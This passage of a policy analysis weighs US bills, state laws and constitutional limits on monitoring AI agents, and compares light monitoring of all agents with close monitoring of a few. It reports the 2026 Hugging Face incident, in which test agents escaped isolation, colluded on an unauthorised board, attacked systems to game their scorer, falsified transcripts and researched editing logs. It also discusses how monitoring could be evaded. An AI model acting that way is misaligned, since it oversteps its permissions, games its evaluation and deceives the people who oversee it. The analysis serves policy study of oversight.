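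The AI LEAD Act, a separate bill by Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products, according to the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. People harmed by an AI system could then bring product liability claims.

### State laws and voluntary promises

No federal law generally requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models, as CNA explained in September. California's 2025 frontier law partly fills this gap by requiring developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish how they assess severe risks, including the risk that a model escapes human control. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

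Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, although some cases in which a model deceives its developer also count. Developers might therefore not have to report an agent that broke into a company and copied its files.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the reporting time to 72 hours. Both laws apply to developers of the most powerful models, so neither would affect the architecture firm. They can give a state information about a developer's safety plans and serious accidents, but they do not require anyone to record what a particular agent did.

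California's government proposed going further on 18 November. Varona (2026) reports that the state's recommendations for legislation include safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies. The recommendations have no legal force unless the legislature enacts them. The emergency proposals could raise the hardest legal questions, because a state order to shut down a popular model could affect users in all the other states.

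The Trump administration has relied mostly on voluntary measures. An executive order of 2 June directed agencies to develop a framework that would let developers give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. On 29 September six technology companies signed a White House accord covering internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, but it is not legally enforceable. Neither measure requires companies to monitor their customers' agents.

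The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer and Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require developers to let the National Security Agency examine powerful models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The examination would cover what a model can do, not the traffic of agents that later use it.

### The end of this Congress

The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed both houses by then expires. A sponsor can introduce the same text in the new Congress, but it gets a new number and must go through committee again. The bills in the table had little time left in early December.

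| Measure | Which of the five duties it contains | Who would read the records | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI AGENT Act | Identification and logging | The user | In the Senate Commerce Committee |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Identification, logging and probably an operator-run checkpoint, for federal agencies and contractors | The organisation that runs the agent | Announced in September |
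| AI Kill Switch Act | Access | Homeland Security | Introduced in the House |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | None | Courts and prosecutors, if a case arises | Announced in October |
| California frontier law | None | The state receives incident reports | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | None | The state will receive incident reports | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| White House accord | None | No government right to read agents' records | Signed in September, voluntary |

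The November elections gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). They will still need Republican help to pass AI laws, because most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

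Bills with sponsors from both parties, including the AI Kill Switch Act and the Stop Rogue AI Act, therefore have a better chance of passing. Moran also co-chairs a new House caucus on AI safety, which plans to help write AI bills.

### A federal channel statute and freedom of speech

A hypothetical statute from the new Congress could go much further and require every business that ran an AI agent to send the agent's traffic through a gateway that a federal agency had approved. The gateway would attach an ID to each request and keep traffic data and tool calls for six months. Officials would need legal process to read these records, which would answer much of the Fourth Amendment objection. Large websites would have to offer an interface for agents and block agents that connected any other way.

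The ID would be compelled speech, because the government would make the operator state something it might prefer not to. But the Supreme Court held in *Zauderer* (1985) that governments may require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services if the requirement is justified and not unduly burdensome. A code that identifies an agent's operator seems to qualify.

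The Court set a limit in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required clinics that opposed abortion to post notices telling women about state-funded services, including abortion. The Court held 5–4 that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment. *Zauderer* did not apply, because the notice concerned services that the state provided, and abortion was a controversial topic. An agent's ID, by contrast, would describe the operator's own software.

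Operators would have a stronger objection if the statute required them to judge their agents' behaviour. *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a California law that made large social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The Ninth Circuit held that these reports probably compelled the companies to express views on contested subjects, and California later agreed not to enforce that part of the law. A duty to report whether an agent had been "deceptive" or "harmful" might meet the same objection. Congress would be safer requiring only facts that software can record automatically, such as times, addresses and tool names.

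The people who use agents have their own speech rights, whether or not an agent's output counts as speech. The gateway would record a newspaper's agent contacting confidential sources, for example, or a union's agent writing to members who don't want their employer to know about them.

*Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) would help such users. California required charities to give the state the names of their major donors, supposedly to detect fraud. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement because the state collected sensitive information from tens of thousands of charities but made little use of it in investigations. A gateway that recorded every business's agents to catch a few dangerous ones would have a similar weakness.

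The government's best precedent may be *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), which upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. The Court accepted that the checks burdened adults' speech but considered the burden incidental to keeping children out. It applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Congress could argue that a gateway likewise controls what software does, whatever the user is discussing. But the Texas law forbids websites to retain the identifying information, while the gateway would keep a six-month history, which limits the comparison.

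Congress could make a monitoring requirement easier to defend under the First Amendment by applying it only to activities such as payments, account changes and attempts to enter computer systems. Goodman makes the related point that the AI AGENT Act's focus on commerce helps it avoid the most serious First Amendment arguments. A requirement limited to these activities would miss some of the reconnaissance before an attack, but it would not cover most reading and writing.

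### Takings

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corp.* (1982) concerned a New York law that forced landlords to let a cable company attach wires and small boxes to their buildings. The Supreme Court held that a permanent physical occupation is a taking, no matter how little space it takes up. If the statute made the architecture firm keep a government-owned inspection device in its server room, the firm could rely on this case.

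A law could avoid the *Loretto* problem by making each firm buy or rent its own gateway. The Court said its ruling did not threaten laws that make landlords provide smoke detectors or mailboxes, partly because landlords own those things and can decide how to install them. A firm with its own gateway would be in much the same position. It could still complain about the cost, but courts rarely treat the cost of complying with a regulation as a taking.

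Website operators would make a different argument, based on *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021). A California regulation let union organisers enter farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that this right of entry was a taking. A marketplace might argue that a requirement to provide an agent interface similarly forces it to admit visitors it wants to keep out.

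The marketplace would probably lose, because the Court distinguished the farms from businesses open to the public, and a marketplace already invites the customers for whom the agents act. Warner's draft strengthens the defence by giving agents no more access than their users have and by letting platforms charge reasonable fees for heavy use. Requests arriving at a server also probably do not occupy property the way people on a farm do.

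Confidential data may be the more serious issue. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Court held that trade secrets can be property and that the government may have to pay if it discloses them after promising confidentiality. Agents' tool calls could reveal a company's suppliers or methods. Congress could reduce this risk by keeping the records confidential. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, exempts companies' nonpublic submissions from freedom-of-information laws. Even if a court found a taking, the usual remedy would be payment, so the statute would normally stay in force.

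### Which software is an agent?

A law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids or if it allows arbitrary enforcement. The word "agent" raises this difficulty for the channel statute. If Congress defined an agent as software that acts with limited human involvement, the architecture firm could not easily tell whether the law applied when an employee approved every payment but not every web search. It might also be unsure whether the law covered a simple program that its agent had written and left running.

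Warner's definition covers only software that a user has expressly authorised to act in a transparent, documented, limited and revocable way. This works for a law that gives well-behaved agents access to platforms, but a monitoring law that used it would not cover a rogue agent that nobody had authorised.

The AI Kill Switch Act mostly avoids the word by using thresholds for revenue and computing costs. But it defines loss of control to include a model pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, this might cover an agent that bought a $450 monitor when the limit was $400. A provider facing fines of up to $2 million a day for failing to report incidents might report every such mistake.

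Courts are more lenient towards vague rules for businesses than towards vague criminal laws. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court said that businesses can be expected to study the rules in advance and may be able to ask an agency to clarify them. Laws with civil penalties can also be less precise than laws with criminal penalties. Congress could therefore defend the statute if most cases were clear and an agency could settle the rest.

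The statute could be even better if it used a test that operators can check. For example, it might cover software that uses an AI model to choose its next action and can take more than ten actions in a row without a person's approval. Ten is arbitrary, but operators would know whether the law applied to them. Some would set their agents to stop after nine actions, which might be good if a person then reviewed the work properly.

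### A mandate from a single state

A state could try to pass the same law, but federal law might override it. For example, the federal Stored Communications Act generally bars companies that carry or store messages for the public from giving the content to a government without legal process, so a state could not require them to send their customers' messages to a state office automatically. A state would have more freedom to require an operator to log its own agent's actions.

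New federal statutes could affect how far states can regulate AI agents. Warner's draft would displace state laws only where they are inconsistent with it. The FRONTIER Act is a House bill on audits of AI developers. Lau and colleagues cite a report that one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it to displace only state AI laws that are weaker than the federal rules. A strict state law on agents might survive both bills. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot invalidate a state law by itself.

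The Constitution also limits how far states may burden interstate commerce. California could argue that its law covered only agents that businesses ran in California or used to deal with its residents. *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) would help, because the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although most of the farms affected were in other states. The Court rejected the idea that a state law is almost automatically invalid because it has practical effects in other states.

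A rule about traffic routes is harder to confine to one state than a rule about what shops may sell. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), Illinois required curved mudguards on trucks, while Arkansas required straight ones. A truck crossing between the states might have had to stop and change its mudguards, and the Court struck down the Illinois rule. If California and New York required different gateways, an agent buying from a New York shop for a California firm might face the same problem. In *Ross*, the Court mentioned such transport cases without overruling them.

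A state would reduce this risk by accepting any gateway that met a national standard, such as a NIST standard. Operators could then use the same gateway everywhere, and the state would still decide which agents had to use it.

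## Light monitoring of all agents against close monitoring of a few

A legislature that required monitored channels would have to decide how many agents to put in them and how much to record about each. Light monitoring collects a little information, such as an ID or traffic data, about nearly every agent. Close monitoring inspects the content and actions of a small group. Harmful agent sessions are probably rare, so even an accurate check of all agents would produce mostly false alarms.

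### An invented example

Suppose the agents in one country run 10 million sessions a day, and 10 of these are harmful. These numbers and the error rates below are invented.

A light check of every session catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. In about 10 million sessions, 10 of them harmful, it finds 9 of the harmful ones and produces about 10,000 false alerts, so fewer than one alert in 1,000 is real.

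A close check covers the 100,000 sessions that look riskiest in advance, or 1% of the total. Because it includes reading content, it catches 99% of the harmful sessions it covers and wrongly flags only 0.01% of the harmless ones. If the 100,000 include five of the ten harmful sessions, the check finds about five and produces about 10 false alerts, so about one alert in three is real. It misses the other five harmful sessions because they are outside the 1% it covers.

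Two-stage monitoring runs the light check on every session, then runs the close check only on the roughly 10,000 that the light check flagged. If the two checks' errors are independent, this finds 99% of the 9 harmful sessions, or about 9, and leaves one false alert.

| Design | Harmful sessions found | False alerts | Sessions whose content is inspected | Staff time at 30 minutes per final alert |
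|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light check of all | 9 | 10,000 | None | 5,000 hours |
| Close check of the riskiest 1% | 5 | 10 | 100,000 | 7 or 8 hours |
| Two-stage, independent errors | 9 | 1 | 10,000 | 5 hours |
| Two-stage, worst overlap of errors | 9 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 500 hours |

The two checks' errors would probably not be independent, because the same harmless sessions may confuse both. For example, a security company's agent may try to break into a client's network with the client's permission. If the close check examined all 10 million sessions, it would wrongly flag about 1,000. In the worst case, the light check also flags all of those 1,000, and two-stage monitoring produces 1,000 false alerts instead of one. A regulator should therefore measure the close check's error rate on sessions that the light check has flagged, not on ordinary ones.

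How much the two checks' misses overlap matters much less, because two-stage monitoring finds an average of 8.9 to 9 harmful sessions regardless. The bigger danger is that attackers learn to look ordinary to the light check, because the close check covers only the sessions that the light check flags. If the light check caught only half the harm, two-stage monitoring would find about five harmful sessions, no more than the close check of the riskiest 1%.

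Harmful sessions may also resemble one another. If all ten belong to one attack and use the same method, the light check might catch all of them on nine days out of ten and none on the tenth. On the days it catches them, a single real alert could lead investigators to the whole attack.

The assumed false-alarm rate of 0.1% is low. One of the stronger methods that Li and colleagues tested had a rate of 1%, which would produce 100,000 false alerts a day. But harm might also be more common than the example assumes. With 1,000 harmful sessions a day and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about one in 12 alerts from light monitoring would be real.

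Regulators would struggle to measure how much harm the light check misses, because staff who read 10,000 randomly chosen sessions a day would find a harmful one only about once every 100 days. Regulators would instead have to stage attacks and count how many the check caught.

### Two programmes for telephone records

The US National Security Agency (NSA) monitored a whole population lightly for more than a decade. It began collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk after the September 2001 attacks, and from 2006 the FISA court approved the programme under section 215 of the Patriot Act. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what the callers said.

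The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) describes a programme in which phone companies sent new records to the NSA daily, and the NSA kept them for five years. Before an analyst could search for a number, one of 22 designated officials had to find a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that it was associated with terrorism. The analyst could then follow the chain of contacts from that number for up to three steps.

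The board, an independent federal agency with access to classified files, found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation, and knew of none in which the programme's records had directly helped to discover or stop a plot. It examined 12 success stories from the intelligence agencies, some of which showed more than one kind of benefit. In five, the records showed that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts. In seven, they added or confirmed details, but the FBI had obtained nearly all of these in other ways. Only one case arguably involved finding an unknown suspect, a man in San Diego who had sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. The FBI might have found him anyway, because his number was already linked to other investigations.

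Officials often cited the 2009 plan to bomb the New York subway. The NSA discovered that plot by monitoring the emails of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan, which was close monitoring of a known target. The bulk records contributed one telephone number, belonging to an accomplice whom the FBI already knew about.

Two of the board's five members opposed its recommendation to end the programme. One of them, Rachel Brand, argued that a preventive programme's value does not depend only on whether it has already stopped an attack. That is a fair point, since large attacks are rare. But the board also found little sign that the programme produced results that targeted requests to phone companies could not have, and this is stronger evidence against bulk collection than the lack of foiled plots.

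The board considered the harm to privacy serious, although it found no significant intentional misuse. It expected people doing sensitive but lawful work, such as journalists and campaigners, to have less trust that their contacts would stay confidential.

In 2015 Congress replaced bulk collection with a narrower programme. Phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed a court order to obtain those within two steps of a suspicious number. Even so, 14 orders in 2018 brought in 434 million records about more than 19 million phone numbers, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported in 2020. Two of the board's members wrote that the programme had produced only 15 intelligence reports and had given the FBI unique information only twice. The NSA shut the programme down in 2019.

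Chains of contact could spread even faster among agents, because millions of them may use the same model provider or tool server. An order covering everything within two steps of one suspicious agent might include most of the agents in a country. A statute would have to exclude connections through widely used services.

### How often investigators use banks' reports

Banks provide better evidence for broad monitoring. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, they must file a suspicious activity report if a transaction of $5,000 or more may involve crime. Typically, software flags transactions and staff decide which to report. Banks must also file currency transaction reports, the cash reports at issue in *Shultz*, whether or not a transaction looks suspicious.

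The *Year in Review for FY 2025* from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 21.5 million currency transaction reports that year. Government agencies searched the bureau's data more than 63.9 million times. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) searched it in 94% of their cases. At the FBI, the share of active investigations linked to reports ranged from about 15% in international terrorism to 48% in a programme on organised drug crime.

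A report can be linked to a case without having helped to solve it. Only 11.7% of the IRS's new criminal investigations began with a report under the Act, and about nine in ten of those began with a suspicious activity report. Investigators therefore seem to use the reports mainly to learn more about people they already suspect. In a FinCEN survey of about 1,400 users, 91% of those who searched the data found it valuable, but people who use a database regularly are likely to think well of it. FinCEN does not say what share of suspicious activity reports anyone has ever read.

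According to the Government Accountability Office's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's portal to open only about 5.4% of the currency transaction reports filed from 2014 to 2023. The $10,000 threshold for filing a report dates from 1972. Had it risen with inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and banks would have filed at least 90% fewer reports each year since 2014.

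A report that nobody has read may still be useful, since nobody knows in advance which ones an investigator will need. In 2020 the GAO reported that law enforcement agencies feared higher thresholds would harm their investigations. But doubling the thresholds for both kinds of report would have cut currency transaction reports by 65% in 2018 and suspicious activity reports by only 21%. A fixed limit therefore tends to generate reports about ordinary behaviour. If a law on agents set a fixed limit, such as an amount above which someone must report a purchase, it should also require regular adjustment of that limit.

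The telephone programme did badly at finding unknown threats, but bank reports help investigators who already have a suspect. So a light record of which operator ran which agent would probably be most useful after an attack.

### What each kind of record would have shown in July 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during tests of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

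The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and the company cut off their access on 13 July. It disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

#### Identity records

Hugging Face knew that an AI agent system had attacked it, but did not learn which model was responsible even after reconstructing more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI said its models were responsible five days after the breach was disclosed (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

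If each request had carried a verified ID, Hugging Face could have contacted OpenAI as soon as it noticed the intrusion. But OpenAI had not meant these agents to be on the internet, so it would have had little reason to give them IDs for outside websites. The agents also used other people's credentials. So a duty to identify agents might not have worked here unless Hugging Face could have recognised and refused agents without IDs.

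#### Traffic data

Traffic data could have given the earliest warning. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, about six weeks before the breach. Any outside connection is suspicious when an agent is supposed to be offline, so a simple check for such connections would produce few false alarms.

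OpenAI had some of this information and did not act on it adequately. In early July heavy agent activity caused an outage, and the security team opened an incident. The leaders handling that incident did not realise the significance of the agents' messages to one another, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs. More data would not have solved this problem without a rule about who had to respond.

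An internet carrier or government agency would have learned much less from the same traffic. It would mostly have seen encrypted connections from an AI company to services that AI developers use every day. OpenAI could tell that the connections were wrong because it knew which agents should have been offline.

#### Content

Agents often wrote down what they were doing and why. METR found that some agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined in anyway. OpenAI has software that checks models' written reasoning for misconduct, but it was not running on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

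The claim is plausible, given what the agents wrote. But OpenAI made it after learning what to look for, and does not say how many false alarms the software would have raised. Confirming OpenAI's claims was outside the scope of METR's investigation.

A monitored channel between agents and websites would not normally have captured this reasoning, which passes between the model and the agent's software. It would have captured the agents' requests to Hugging Face if the agents had used the channel and it could decrypt the requests. A law meant to capture the reasoning as well would have to cover the model provider or the operator.

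Content records were also imperfect. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. Some of the agents' activity was missing from the data. The three investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. They spent about $400,000 in computing credits, including on experiments. Routine monitoring should cost far less per session than such an inquiry, but a close check of 100,000 sessions a day would also have to rely mostly on AI reviewers.

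A close check of the riskiest 1% would probably have included these agents, because they were testing hacking skills under reduced safeguards. The attack therefore supports close monitoring of developers' own dangerous tests much more than it supports monitoring the architecture firm's agent.

### Evasion

Bank customers often split cash payments to stay below the reporting threshold, a practice called structuring. Banks cited it in 1.25 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2025, according to FinCEN. An operator could similarly divide a harmful task among many short sessions so that none crossed a limit.

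The Treasury responded to structuring in 1987 by making banks add up related cash transactions. The GAO found that this rule was sometimes unclear to banks, and some law enforcement agencies said that large combined reports about unrelated people were not useful. Adding up agent sessions would also require someone to link all of an operator's sessions, which would create the kind of profile that separate IDs for each service are meant to prevent.

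Operators could also move to systems the law does not cover by running a downloaded model on their own computers or by using a foreign provider or a small one below the law's threshold. If half the harmful sessions in the example moved away, two-stage monitoring would find four or five, while the remaining operators would cause about as many false alerts as before.

Close monitoring gives an operator a stronger reason to leave the monitored channel, because it reveals more about their business and probably costs more per agent. Light monitoring is easier to tolerate but gives every operator some reason to leave. Under either design, deliberate attackers would probably leave first, so the records, like China's planned register, would be more useful for detecting malfunctions than crimes.

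Agents may also evade monitoring on their own. Agents in the July attack researched how to edit or delete their transcripts because they wrongly believed the scorer would read them. A log that an agent's own machine writes is therefore weaker evidence than one from a gateway the agent cannot alter, which is one of the better arguments for requiring a checkpoint rather than only requiring logs.

### Who should hold the records

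Operators and model providers already hold most of the useful data and can act on it fastest, but they may not want outsiders to see evidence of their mistakes. OpenAI let METR's investigators work at its offices for six days and gave them about 1,300 transcripts, but it could remove non-public information from their report. METR says that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR also says that, while drafting and editing the report, it considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future.

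METR documented 44 cases in which developers' agents acted against users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. It now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with broad access that includes running the models involved (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). A law could give investigators this access after a serious incident without giving them everyone's traffic in advance.

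If the government held the records, investigators would not depend on a company's goodwill. But the privacy board warned that large government collections invite "mission creep", in which officials gradually find new uses for the data. A central collection would also be a target for spies like the Salt Typhoon hackers, and it could overrun its budget as the Consolidated Audit Trail did.

American banks already answer law enforcement queries without handing over their whole databases. Under section 314(a) of the Patriot Act, a law enforcement agency that reasonably suspects someone of terrorism or money laundering can ask banks, through FinCEN, whether they have an account or transaction for that person. In fiscal year 2025, agencies made 1,065 requests about 6,883 subjects, and 13,887 institutions gave 64,259 positive responses.

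A similar system for agents could have helped Hugging Face. An authority could have asked the main model providers whether their agents had contacted the company's systems on 11 July. OpenAI would then have had to search its records before its own alert on 19 July. The system would depend on honest answers and good records, and each request would reveal something about an investigation to many companies. Even so, the system would be much less intrusive than a central database.

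Operators could make their logs more trustworthy by sending an outside body a digital fingerprint of each day's log, which is a short code computed from the log. If someone later changed the log, it would no longer match the fingerprint. The outside body would not need to see the log. The fingerprint would not reveal an entry that was false from the start.

Legislators must also decide how long the records are kept. OpenAI dates the first message on its agents' unauthorised board to 12 May, ten weeks before it linked the agents to the attack. A 30-day log would have lost the earliest warnings. Six months would have been enough, which makes the NSA's five-year retention period look excessive.

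Two-stage monitoring has a privacy drawback that the example does not show. A light check based on traffic data may raise its alert only after a session has ended, and the close check can then cover that session only if somebody kept its content. Because nobody knows in advance which sessions the light check will flag, the operator or provider would have to keep the content of all 10 million sessions for at least a short time. Otherwise, the close check could cover only what an agent did after the alert. In Europe, even a duty to keep everyone's traffic data would normally require a serious threat to national security, on the CJEU's scale.

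### When to move an agent to close monitoring

The NSA's test of "reasonable, articulable suspicion" is a sensible minimum because it requires a specific reason that others can check. The NSA applied the test only after collecting everyone's records, but a law on agents could apply it before anyone reads the content of a session.

In the example, a light alert alone would not meet that test, since more than 999 in 1,000 such alerts are false. The law could let the operator's software run the close check on flagged sessions and let officials see content only if that check also raised an alert. Officials would still need the reason for the alert, not just a score.

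The July attack suggests that good reasons might include an agent contacting the internet when it should be offline, using somebody else's credentials, altering its own log, or exchanging messages with agents that should be separate from it. A victim's report with matching times would also be strong evidence.

OpenAI uses a broader trigger for its own work. It now monitors the written reasoning in all training and evaluations that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most capable class of models, it also monitors all other tool use. This seems reasonable for a developer's internal tests, which have little effect on customers' privacy. A law that required close monitoring of every customer with a powerful model would be harder to justify, because the architecture firm might use the same model to buy its monitor.

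A permanent list of risky agents could still be useful in case attackers learn to evade light monitoring. Adding close checks of the riskiest 1% to two-stage monitoring would raise the number of harmful sessions found from 8.9 to only about 9.4, and would require inspecting the content of 11 times as many sessions. But if attackers learned to avoid half the alerts from light monitoring, adding these checks would raise the number from about 5 to 7.4. These figures assume that errors are independent and that the listed agents cause half the harm. A list based on dangerous tools or past incidents is more likely to capture that share than one based on an operator's size.

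The operator can start monitoring its own agent closely at once. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A government order could take longer, but it would have to come quickly enough to help during an attack that lasts a weekend. An official could issue a short emergency order, and a judge could review it within a day or so.

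Close monitoring also needs an end date. The FISA court renewed its approval of the bulk telephone programme about every 90 days for more than seven years, so periodic renewal did little to limit it. An order to monitor one agent should expire after a few weeks unless investigators present new evidence about that agent.
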